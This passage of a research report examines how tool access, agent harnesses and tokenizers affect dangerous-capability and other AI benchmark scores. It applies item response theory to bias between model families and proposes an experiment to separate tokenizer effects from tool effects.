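Six of the 40 Cybench challenges involve reverse engineering. All four models in the first report solved the two easiest in at least eight of ten attempts, and none solved the three hardest. On the remaining challenge, Crushing, o1-preview succeeded in eight of ten attempts and GPT-4o in one. As in the biology comparison, these two models share a tokenizer and had the same tools, so tokenization is unlikely to explain the gap, although one challenge is not much evidence.

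Evaluators have practical reasons for leaving out a tool-free baseline. Many challenges require the model to interact with a running system, which it can't do without tools. Even a challenge that consists of a single program may be too long to paste into a prompt. One recent benchmark includes a password checker written in 17 lines of C that compiles to 14,416 bytes, or 28,832 hexadecimal digits. Another of its programs, written in 37 lines of Go, compiles to 1,245,319 bytes, or about 1.25 million tokens at two hexadecimal digits per token. The evaluator could paste only the relevant function, but finding that function is part of the challenge.

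A tool-free run can also measure memorization. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of CTF challenges without the programs or any tools. The models reproduced flags from picoCTF, a public collection with many published solutions, but showed very little sign of this on a second collection, NYU-CTF. A model that recalls a flag has not analysed any machine code, so the result can't serve as a baseline for how well it reads machine code.

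### Same tools, different scores

David and Gervais (2026) built *CrackMeBench*, the benchmark with the 17-line password checker, from small practice programs that accept only a certain password, file or key. They gave three models the same reverse-engineering tools, including disassemblers, a decompiler, debuggers and Python libraries. They listed every tool in the prompt and told the models to treat decompiled code as a hypothesis. Each model had five minutes and three submissions per program.

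| Set of programs | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 newly generated programs | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| The harder six of those 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Eight public programs | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Equal access to disassemblers did not make the scores equal. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude on 12 programs could easily be chance, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi is harder to explain that way. The version of Kimi tested was an early one from July 2025, so it was probably a weaker model to begin with. The five-minute limit may also have favoured faster models. David and Gervais didn't report a tool-free condition in their main comparison, so it is unclear whether the tools narrowed or widened the gaps.

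The tokenizer could still affect these scores by changing how many tokens a conversation uses. The harness shortened long command output before passing it to the model, and it could drop earlier messages when a conversation exceeded the model's token limit. A disassembly listing can use up that limit quickly. If one tokenizer needs 1.35 times as many tokens as another for the same listing, a model using it can fit only about 74% as much of the listing within the same limit.

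This may matter in practice. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues tested three agents on 24 reverse-engineering challenges and read the logs of the failed attempts. They identified four recurring weaknesses: limited context, too much trust in what the tools showed, bias from training, and a tendency to stick with a failing plan. Only limited context has an obvious connection to the tokenizer.

Benkraouda and colleagues looked more closely at where agents get stuck. They ran nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 challenges with a fixed set of tools, and divided the work into eight stages. Some stages, such as running a disassembler or writing a program that solves the challenge, leave a visible trace. For stages that require understanding, such as recognizing the algorithm or stating what conditions a correct password must meet, a separate language model judged the agent's logs without being shown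 whether the agent had succeeded. The researchers checked these judgments against a human expert's.

On hard challenges, the agents usually recovered the program's structure but stalled when they had to understand the algorithm. Few of these attempts succeeded even with larger budgets and more reasoning effort. The disassembler had already translated the bytes into instructions by then, so a better way to read bytes would probably not have helped much. The tokenizer may still have contributed, because understanding the algorithm means reading many lines of tokenized code, but failing to grasp what a program is doing looks more like a lack of skill than a tokenization problem.

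Models also find programs much harder to analyse without source code, even when they have tools. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that current agents still struggle with machine code despite strong results on source code. Its benchmark is more realistic than small practice programs. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) describes 19 purpose-built programs that average almost 17,000 lines of code, with added protections that make them harder to analyse. A disassembler does not piece together the thousands of instructions in programs like these, so the model has to do it.

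### Changing the tool or the input

Measuring what a disassembler or decompiler contributes requires changing only the tool while keeping the model and the challenge fixed. Few studies seem to do this. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) comes close. It tests language models that turn a compiled function back into source code, using either objdump's disassembly or Ghidra's decompiled code as input. But it gives the disassembly to a model with 6.7 billion parameters and the Ghidra output to a different model with 9 billion. If the second model does better, the reason could be the input, the model's size or its training.

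In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Iordache (2026) used a cleaner design in a neighbouring field, setting out to measure how much each additional tool helps models with 15 cryptography tasks. The models worked in Python and could install any libraries they needed. Cryptography tasks often depend on exact strings and long numbers, so tools could plausibly reduce a tokenizer effect. But Python also does the arithmetic, and a library may already contain the algorithm the model would otherwise have to write. As with the reaction predictors in chemistry, a higher score with tools would not show which of these caused the improvement.

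## Which test items still separate models once tools are allowed?

When a tool can answer a question almost by itself, strong and weak models both get it right, and the question no longer helps rank them. A question still separates models if they have to choose a method, prepare the input or notice that a result is wrong. Tools can also widen the gaps between models, because some questions are too hard for all of them without software.

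### A formula for a single item

Exam designers use item response theory (IRT) to estimate the chance that a given test-taker will answer a given item correctly. Its two-parameter version is:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

P is the chance of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and a model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises as ability increases past b. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability.

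Another term, δ (delta), can represent one model family's disadvantage on the item:

P = σ(a(θ − b) − δ)

For families without the disadvantage, δ is zero. A positive δ means that the item shows DIF against that family.

Suppose two models of ability 1 attempt an item with a = 1 and b = 1. The first has no penalty, so its chance of answering correctly is σ(0), or 50%. The second has a penalty of 1, so its chance is σ(−1), or 27%. A third model, with ability 0 and no penalty, also has a 27% chance. From this item alone, an evaluator can't tell a capable model with a bad tokenizer from a weaker model.

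If a tool removes the penalty and also makes the item much easier, lowering b to −3, both models of ability 1 have a 98% chance of success and the weaker model, of ability 0, has a 95% chance. This removes the bias, but also most of the item's power to separate abilities. To separate ability 1 from ability 0 by two standard errors, an evaluator would need about 34 such items without tools and about 290 with them.

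The table adds two less fortunate outcomes.

| Situation | Ability 1, unaffected family | Ability 1, affected family | Ability 0, unaffected family |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, b = 1, δ = 1 | 50% | 27% | 27% |
| Tool removes the penalty, b = −3, δ = 0 | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Tool leaves the penalty in place, b = −3, δ = 1 | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| Family has trouble calling the tool, b = −3, δ = 4 | 98% | 50% | 95% |

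In the third row, the tokenizer penalty is as large as without tools, but the gap it causes has shrunk from 23 points to 3. A small gap between two very high scores is therefore weak evidence that a tool has removed the bias. In the last row, the tool has created a larger gap than the one it was meant to fix.

The discrimination a is 1 in every row, but the item separates the models badly with tools because it has become far too easy for them. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) uses item information, which takes account of this and equals a²P(1 − P) in the two-parameter model. For the unaffected model of ability 1, item information falls from 0.25 without tools to 0.018 with them.

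This ceiling effect occurred on ChemToolAgent's formula questions, where both models had perfect scores with tools, so evaluators can no longer use those questions to tell which model is better at chemistry. The scores still show that both models can complete the step, which may be all an evaluator needs to know to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

### When tools widen the gaps

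A tool has the opposite effect on an item that starts out too hard. If the tool lowers b from 5 to 1, the chance of success rises from 1.8% to 50% for a model of ability 1, and from 0.7% to 27% for a model of ability 0. The gap between the two models grows from about 1 percentage point to 23.

Something similar happened with the geochemistry questions in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026). PHREEQC is a free program that simulates chemical reactions in water. The test has 200 four-option questions, and a model with tools has to write an input file, run the simulator, find the relevant number in the output and save its answer. It isn't a test of dangerous capabilities, but the researchers compared results with and without tools item by item, which few of the biology and chemistry studies did.

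The last two columns of the table show how often each model answered correctly with tools. One column covers the questions it had got right without tools, and the other covers those it had got wrong. Both are calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | With tools, on items right before | With tools, on items wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 83% | 84% |
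| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 84.0% | 86% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 72.5% | 65% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 54.0% | 56% | 53% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 59% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.5% | 23.5% | Not given | Not given |

Without tools, the scores ranged from 27% to 42%, while always choosing option A would have scored 31.5%. With tools, they ranged from 23.5% to 84%. GPT-5.4 rose from last to third, and GPT-5.1 fell from second to joint fourth. The original order may not mean much, since each tool-free score has a margin of error of about ±7 points.

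Zhang and colleagues emphasize that tools also made models miss some questions they had answered correctly without them, between 10 and 32 for each of the first five models. They attribute these errors to how each model works with the tools.

Guessing probably explains many of the losses. A model that guesses correctly without tools and then gets the question wrong with a simulator hasn't lost an ability. Getting a question right without tools barely predicted whether a model would get it right with them, as we would expect if most of the earlier correct answers were lucky. Opus did almost equally well with tools on the questions it had previously got right and those it had got wrong. The models also favoured certain letters. Sonnet chose C on 101 of the 200 questions, and GPT-5.4 chose B on 109.

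An evaluator therefore can't assume that an item's difficulty and discrimination, estimated without tools, will stay the same once tools are allowed. Translation changes an item much less than adding a tool does, yet even translation can change these estimates. Dhar and colleagues gave 102 small models the same mathematics questions in 11 languages and measured how well the estimates for each item agreed across languages, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination.

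### When tools barely matter

Sometimes tools hardly change which questions a model can answer. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied two open-source agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, that write code to crop images, read charts or do calculations. It compared each agent with the same agent told not to use code, and with a separate model trained without tools. For 93% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, at least one of these two alternatives also found the answer. For Thyme, the figure was 96%. Counting a problem if either alternative solved it makes the overlap look larger, but other results also suggest that the tools helped little. When DeepEyesV2 called a tool, 9.3% of the time it corrected an answer that the tool-free version got wrong, and 9.4% of the time it spoiled one that the tool-free version got right.

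In one example, an agent was asked what a glove was made of and wrote code that only displayed the original picture again. A tool call in the log is therefore not enough to establish that the tool helped.

The two tests probably gave different results because the geochemistry questions need calculations that a model can't do reliably without code, while most of the image questions don't need code. Finding a position in a 5,000-base sequence is more like the geochemistry questions, while judging whether a laboratory protocol would work is more like the image questions. Adding Biopython therefore probably has little effect on how well the protocol task separates models.

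### What the model still has to do

An expert reviewed the remaining failures in the geochemistry test. The weaker GPT models often built the wrong simulation and confidently reported its result. In other cases, the right number was in the output file but the model didn't use it. Opus made subtler mistakes, such as leaving out a setting for electric charge in an input file that otherwise ran normally. It also sometimes kept retrying a simulation until it had used all 24 permitted steps.

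Biology has close equivalents of these mistakes. Suppose a model has a file containing a plasmid and must choose an enzyme that cuts it exactly once. Biopython can list the cutting sites, but its search treats DNA as linear unless the code specifies that it is circular, so it misses any site that spans the end and the beginning of the file. A model that knows plasmids are circular and checks how the function handles them will get the right answer, while another may copy the sequence perfectly, run the same function and choose an enzyme that cuts twice. This item still separates models with tools, and the difference has little to do with how the tokenizer splits DNA. Primer design, which models in LABBench2 still struggled with when they had tools, makes similar demands.

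Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open-weight OpenAI model more than 25,000 times across eight scientific fields, always with tools. On tasks with a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation, the best combinations of model and harness came close to a perfect score when the task was narrow. On tasks where the model had to form and test hypotheses, such as working out which ions a solution contained, even the best combinations stayed below 60% on the broadest versions. Scores also fell steadily from retrieving information, to running a procedure, to reasoning about it, to validating the result.

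To find out what separated the models, the researchers gave them additional questions on knowledge and reasoning in each field. They used IRT to estimate each ability and tested how well the estimates predicted success on the main tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation their statistical model explained. On ion identification, the strongest and weakest models differed in reasoning by more than 5.3 standard units. These exact figures may not generalize, because the study covered only three models, one from 2024. The broader pattern agrees with the reverse-engineering results, where agents with disassemblers usually stalled at understanding the algorithm.

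### Skill with tools as a second ability

The two-parameter formula gives each model a single ability, θ. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that this is enough when one dominant factor drives performance. A biology test with tools may not meet that condition, because a model needs both biological knowledge and skill with software. An IRT model with two abilities replaces aθ with a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂, where θ₁ might be biological knowledge and θ₂ skill with software, and a₁ and a₂ are how much the item depends on each.

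Suppose two model families know equally well how enzymes cut DNA, but one is worse at handling files and fixing failed tool calls. If an evaluator fits a formula with only one ability, that family will seem to have an unexplained disadvantage, with a positive δ, on every item that involves files. Skill with tools will then be a new source of DIF, and an evaluator who assumed that tokenization caused all DIF on sequence items would wrongly attribute this DIF to tokenization.

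The geochemistry researchers showed how much this skill can matter by changing how the model received the simulator's output. In one version, the harness put the output straight into the conversation and cut the middle out of anything over 100,000 characters. In the other, which produced the scores in the table above, the model got a list of section headings and line numbers and had to open the parts it needed.

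The two Claude models and GPT-5.4 scored 0.5 to 2.5 points higher with the list of headings, while GPT-5.2 scored 7.5 points lower and GPT-5.1 scored 9.5 points lower. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 grew from 6.5 points without the list to 18.5 with it, although the questions and the simulator were the same. Gemini's score fell from 47% to 23.5%, mostly because it ran out of steps and gave no answer to 150 questions. Grouping models by developer would have hidden part of this effect, because the three GPT models reacted differently.

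Tools can also change the item. GPT-5.4 wrote simulations that produced more than 100,000 characters of output on 41 questions, compared with 23 for GPT-5.1, probably because its input files were more complete. It then had more text to search. Item response theory (IRT) assumes that every test-taker faces the same item, which is only partly true when a model's early choices determine what it faces later.

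*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harness's contribution to coding test results separately from the language model's. It uses the formula P = σ(θₘ + θₛ − β), where θₘ is the model's ability, θₛ is the harness's contribution and β is the task's difficulty. This allows predictions for untested combinations of model and harness. But adding the two terms assumes that a good harness helps every model by the same amount on the ability scale. The list of headings helped some models and hurt others, which doesn't fit that assumption.

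Ríos-García and colleagues found that the choice of harness accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation. However, they compared just two harnesses, which organized calls to the same tools in different ways. A missing tool, a broken tool or a confusing output format could still have a much larger effect.

### DIF across model families

Differences between model families on individual test items can decide close rankings, even on ordinary tests without tools. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, September 2026) examined five public tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense. It used existing results for thousands of open models, sorted by name into the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families.

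The researchers first predicted each model's answers from a statistical profile of its abilities, with 8 to 128 dimensions depending on the test. They then added a term for each family on each item, like δ except that a positive value means an advantage. An item had high DIF if these terms differed widely between families after the adjustment for ability. The researchers kept the half of the items with the lowest DIF, preserving the original mix of topics and difficulty, and ranked the models again. They picked the items using models from one set of uploaders and ranked models from another, to avoid choosing items that happened to suit the models being ranked.

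Shortening a test will change some rankings no matter which items remain. Zheng and Yang therefore also made 1,000 random selections of items with the same length and the same mix of topics and difficulty. The table shows the results for pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point.

| Test | Near-tied pairs | Pairs reversed using low-DIF items | Pairs reversed using random items (median) |
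|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On the first four tests, 31% to 47% of the near-tied pairs changed order, far more than with random selections. On MMLU-Pro, the original order predicted the new one barely better than chance. The comparison with random selections was necessary because pairs can reverse whichever items the researchers remove, as about a third did on WinoGrande.

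The overall rankings stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 between the old and new orders. No family gained consistently across the tests. Differences between families don't explain all of the effect, because near-tied models within the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than with random items on the same four tests. The size of the effect also depends on the method, since a different way of adjusting for ability cut the excess over random selections on MMLU from 24 points to 9.

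Zheng and Yang did not test tokenizers or tools. Their model families differ in architecture, training and data, and don't match tokenizers neatly, since Llama 2 and Llama 3 use different ones. When two language models labelled the content of 250 high-DIF items and 250 similar items with lower DIF, no type of content was reliably more common among the high-DIF items. The study is good evidence that a one-point lead can depend on which items a test includes, but it doesn't show how much of that dependence comes from tokenization.

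### The case against dropping suspect items

An item that looks biased may be measuring a real ability that one model family lacks. If a family does unusually badly on questions about cutting sites, the cause might be its tokenizer, or its developer might have trained it on very little molecular biology. In the second case, the model is less able to help someone modify DNA, and an evaluator who drops the questions will overestimate that ability. As Sühr and colleagues put it, when a test doesn't work equally well for two groups, either the test is flawed or the trait is different in those groups.

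Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, used a language model to find words that predicted differential item functioning (DIF) between groups of students in more than 42,000 English and mathematics items from American state exams. Many of the words belonged to small topics that the exam designers had included on purpose. Removing items containing those words would have made the groups' results look more alike by leaving part of the syllabus untested. Maeda and Lu recommend that people review items instead of removing them automatically.

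Zheng and Yang accept that their method may not have removed all real differences in ability, and they say that low DIF is no reason to discard an item. They also looked for replacements that required nearly the same abilities as the low-DIF items. Under a strict standard, they found replacements for less than 1% of these items, by scoring weight, on MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU. High-DIF and low-DIF items may therefore test different things, and if so, dropping either group changes what the test measures.

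Dropping items could be especially harmful in biology tests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that most items in WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, separate models poorly, while a few separate them very well. Removing even a handful of those few could make the test much worse at telling models apart.

An evaluator has to decide what a test is for before calling a difference between model families that comes from skill with tools a bias. If the test is meant to measure how much biology a model has learned, trouble with a file format distorts the result. If it is meant to show whether the model could help an attacker who has a computer, using files competently is part of the danger, and items that require it should stay in the test.

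Detecting DIF may be impractical for the leading models. According to Maeda and Lu, a standard analysis needs hundreds or thousands of test-takers in each group for every item. Zheng and Yang could approach those numbers because the public has uploaded thousands of variants of open models, but a dangerous-capability report usually compares only a few models. Publishing results for individual items would let researchers pool them across reports. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for this and found that, in a pool of 122 models, estimates of difficulty and discrimination for 1,000 MMLU-Pro items stayed fairly stable as the mix of models changed. Evaluators have good reason to keep hazardous questions secret, but they could still publish which numbered items each model got right, with and without tools.

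## Do tools make scores comparable across developers?

Giving every model the same tools makes scores more comparable in one respect, because all the models' code runs on the same software. But models differ in how well they work with a given harness, and changing the harness can move a score by tens of points. Harnesses also tend to set limits in tokens, so the choice of tokenizer can affect the result in a new way.

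### The case for a shared tool set

If one company tests its model on DNA questions with Biopython and another tests without any software, nobody can tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models. Giving both models the same version of Python, the same libraries and the same files removes that problem. CAISI, the US government body that succeeded US AISI, recommends standardizing what agents are allowed to do on each benchmark. This makes results more comparable and helps evaluators catch cheating. For example, a model with web access might find the published solution to a hacking challenge that a model without access has to solve.

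The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government members, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to score every model's answers in the same way. How strictly they should standardize prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one.

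The document leaves tests of agents to other guidance, but the same reasoning applies to tools. Using an identical harness shows which model does better in that setup, while adapting the harness to each model comes closer to showing the most each one can do. A company deciding whether its model needs stronger safeguards should care mainly about the most the model can do. A government ranking several companies' models may prefer identical conditions, and a single score can't serve both purposes well.

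### What stays unequal in a shared harness

People who build a harness usually improve it by watching particular models fail. US AISI and UK AISI tuned their October 2024 agents mainly for the Sonnet models because they wanted to know whether the new Sonnet was much more capable than existing models on tasks that could cause harm. This was reasonable, since the tuning made them less likely to miss such an advance. Finding no lead even with agents tuned for the new model would be fairly reassuring.

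Staff spent longer reading Sonnet's failed attempts than GPT-4o's, which makes a small lead over OpenAI's models hard to interpret, as the institutes warned. A five-point lead for Sonnet might have shrunk or disappeared if staff had spent equal time on both.

Installed packages and their versions can favour one model too. US AISI supplied pydna for the cloning questions, but a model trained on little pydna code may write its own simulation and make more mistakes. Newer versions of Biopython replaced `GC`, which returned a percentage, with `gc_fraction`, which returns a number between 0 and 1. A model that learned the old function gets an error message and has to find the new one, and a model that treats the new function's output as a percentage may report a GC content of 0.44% instead of 44%.

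File support depends partly on the developer's API, which is why GPT 5.2 Pro lost points on LABBench2. An evaluator could avoid such losses by putting the files on the machine that runs the code, where any model that can call Python can open them.

Developers also train their models to call tools in particular formats. The institutes let each model use its own developer's tool-calling interface, which is probably fairer than imposing one format on all models. But a harness can still conflict with a model's training in other ways, such as by deleting earlier reasoning that would have stayed in context during training.

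Finally, evaluators must decide how many attempts and how much time to allow. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared what seven developers had reported about their tests. Anthropic had reported the share of capture-the-flag challenges solved at least once in 30 attempts, while OpenAI had reported the share solved at least once in 12. Suppose two equally capable models each have a 5% chance of solving any challenge on a single attempt. If attempts are independent, the model with 12 attempts would score 46% and the one with 30 would score 79%.

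Equal attempts don't guarantee equal effort either. The two institutes gave every model the same number of attempts and messages but didn't adjust for cost, and a reasoning model can do far more work in one message than an older model. A time limit instead favours models that run on faster servers.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

The clearest recent example of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. Models get no instructions and have to work out the rules and goals by playing. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous capabilities. The difference in scores also isn't evidence about tokenization, because the same model with the same tokenizer played under both harnesses.

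In September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary.

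Those two best scores came from different reasoning settings, so the table compares the harnesses at each setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

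The adapter also shrank the gap between the best and worst settings from 45 points with the Standard harness to about 3. The adapter scores were too close to 100% to show much difference, so they aren't evidence that reasoning effort hardly matters in these games. Small differences within either column may be due to chance, because ARC Prize normally runs each setting once.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can greatly exaggerate the progress from one model to the next. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, so its lead is about 55 points instead of 92. That is still a very large improvement, but more than a third of the reported gap came from changing the harness.

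OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Keeping the model's reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that raises its scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the basic finding.

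A harness can also fit the test too closely. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. UK AISI guarded against this in 2024 by adjusting its cyber agent on a separate set of challenges.

Harness effects on biology and chemistry questions are probably much smaller than Astra's 37 points. A game may take hundreds of actions, so a model that loses track of its earlier reasoning does much worse, while a question about GC content may take one tool call. Long reverse-engineering challenges are more like the games. An evaluator who uses a minimal harness for them could easily mistake the harness's poor memory management for the model's lack of hacking skill.

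### Budgets counted in tokens

Some tokenizers split a disassembly listing into more tokens than others do, so less of it fits within the same token limit. The same applies to every file a model reads and every result a tool returns.

The change of tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 gives an idea of how much token counts can differ for the same text. Anthropic put the ratio of new to old token counts at 1.0 to 1.35. Willison measured 1.46 for a long prompt but only 1.08 for a 30-page PDF that was mostly text. None of these figures covers DNA, SMILES strings or disassembly, where the ratio could be quite different.

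Suppose a harness stops a test when the conversation reaches 100,000 tokens. With the older tokenizer, the instructions take 4,000 tokens, and each step (the model's command and the tool's output) takes 10,000. The table shows how many full steps would fit at each ratio if the text stayed the same.

| Tokens relative to the older tokenizer | Instructions | Each step | Full steps that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
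| 1.00 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 1.08 | 4,320 | 10,800 | 8 |
| 1.35 | 5,400 | 13,500 | 7 |
| 1.46 | 5,840 | 14,600 | 6 |

If the task takes eight steps, a model with a ratio of 1.35 will fail even if it makes the same decisions as a model with the older tokenizer. This counts as tokenization bias, because the only reason for the failure is how the tokenizer splits the text. Here tools create a tokenizer effect instead of removing one, since a model without tools would never have received those long outputs.

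The size of the effect depends on which tokens count toward the limit. Many harnesses resend the whole conversation at every step, and some limits include the resent text. The total then grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a ratio of 1.35 reduces a model's steps by about 14% instead of 26%.

Limits on reply length can also stop a model partway through copying a long string of numbers or DNA. These limits probably mattered little in the 2024 tests, where every model could write at least 4,096 tokens per step and almost always finished before reaching a limit.

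A tokenizer that uses more tokens may also have an advantage. Its tokens are shorter on average, and the letter-finding experiments suggest that models find positions somewhat more easily in short tokens. The same tokenizer could therefore help a model on a pasted sequence and hurt it on a task with long tool outputs, and the two effects could cancel out in a total score.

One way to avoid this problem is to set limits in characters instead of tokens. ARC Prize's original harness started dropping old messages at 175,000 characters, while OpenAI set its limit at 175,000 tokens. OpenAI considers these limits similar because most of the game text is grids, which its tokenizer splits into about one token per character. If another company's tokenizer put two grid characters in each token, the same token limit would hold about twice as much of the game.

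A limit on the number of steps is also less sensitive to the tokenizer. Limits on money or time are not much better than token limits, because developers charge by the token and more tokens take longer to generate. For instance, Opus 4.7 costs the same per token as Opus 4.6 but uses more tokens, so Willison expected it to cost around 40% more to use. Every model also has a maximum conversation length in tokens, which an evaluator can't change. Evaluators can address this by setting generous limits and publishing the share of attempts that reached them. If almost none did, the limits probably had little effect on the comparison.

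### How developers report tool access

Readers can allow for these differences only if developers describe them. In its July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic and OpenAI named specific tools for several of their cyber tests. For biology, Anthropic said more generally that its models had access to "various tools and agentic harnesses". OpenAI scored its multiple-choice biology questions by taking the model's most common answer out of 32. The institute found no mention of tools or repeated attempts from Google DeepMind or Meta, and no reported tests from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

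In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked more closely at the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because these were among the most detailed at the time. None of the three fully described how the evaluators had elicited the model's best performance, which includes the tools they provided. Reporting also varied within the o3 report, which at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test but only 8 of 22 for another.

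An undescribed change in test conditions matters because it can hide differences between models. OpenAI tested o1 and o3 on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, in a format with one correct option per question, and both models scored 59%. When SecureBio, which designed the test, required models to identify every correct option, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The easier format had hidden this nine-point difference, and an easy tool condition can have the same effect.

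These reports all date from the first half of 2025, so they are weak evidence of what developers disclose now. Reed and colleagues applied criteria from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which appears to be the most specific public standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Two of its 28 criteria directly concern tools.

The criterion on elicitation requires a report to state whether the model had tools and whether the evaluator used a harness. For agent tests, the report should also describe the tools and the environment they ran in. Full credit requires much more detail, including the maximum time or number of tokens and the settings that control randomness.

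To meet the criterion on alternative conditions, a developer must report results from major variations, such as different access to tools, or state that the evaluator didn't run any. A developer can get full credit without publishing a tool-free score if it explains why it has none. Neither criterion requires two details that would take only a few lines to report: how many tokens the test material uses with each model's tokenizer, and whether long strings were supplied in the prompt or in files.

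The standard's example of good reporting also shows how easily two conditions can change at once. McCaslin and colleagues describe an invented model that scores 47.3% normally, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% with both the better harness and a larger budget. But the last score is the best of five runs, while the other two are averages of five runs. A reader can tell that the harness added about 5 points, but not how much of the next 11 came from the budget.

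Official guidance is more general. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on testing models and agents in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft and notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to demonstrate internal and external validity. Reproducing a test with tools requires knowing which tools the model had, but this general requirement leaves the developer to decide how much to publish.

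ARC Prize's testing policy has a simpler rule, which is to keep code execution and other extra tools off by default and declare any exceptions. ARC Prize also publishes the token limits it sets for each model and labels every ARC-AGI-3 score with the harness that produced it. It reports when timeouts prevent it from completing a run at some reasoning level. Developers could adopt most of this for dangerous-capability tests without revealing any hazardous questions.

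### An experiment with tokenizers and tools

Better reporting would show how harnesses differ, but not how much of a score gap comes from the tokenizer. To measure that, researchers need to test versions of one model that differ only in their tokenizers, each with and without tools.

The fourteen TokSuite models differ only in their tokenizers, as this comparison requires, but they are probably too small and too lightly trained to use tools reliably. Researchers could instead train models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same text, using perhaps four tokenizers, and give them all the same training in tool use. One chemistry system of about that size works well with tools. Researchers should train each version at least twice from different random starting values to account for chance differences.

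The items should use random DNA sequences, made-up molecules and harmless machine code, so that a program can generate thousands of them and no model can have memorized the answers. The strings should range from about 30 characters to several thousand. Each version would attempt every item under five conditions.

| How the string arrives | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted into the prompt | The basic gap between tokenizers | The gap that remains when the model must copy the string |
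| Pasted with spaces between characters | The gap when most characters have their own token | The gap when the model copies or removes the spaces |
| In a file | Not possible | The gap that remains when the model doesn't need to copy |

If A and B are the success rates of two versions, the quantity to estimate is the interaction:

(A − B without tools) − (A − B with tools)

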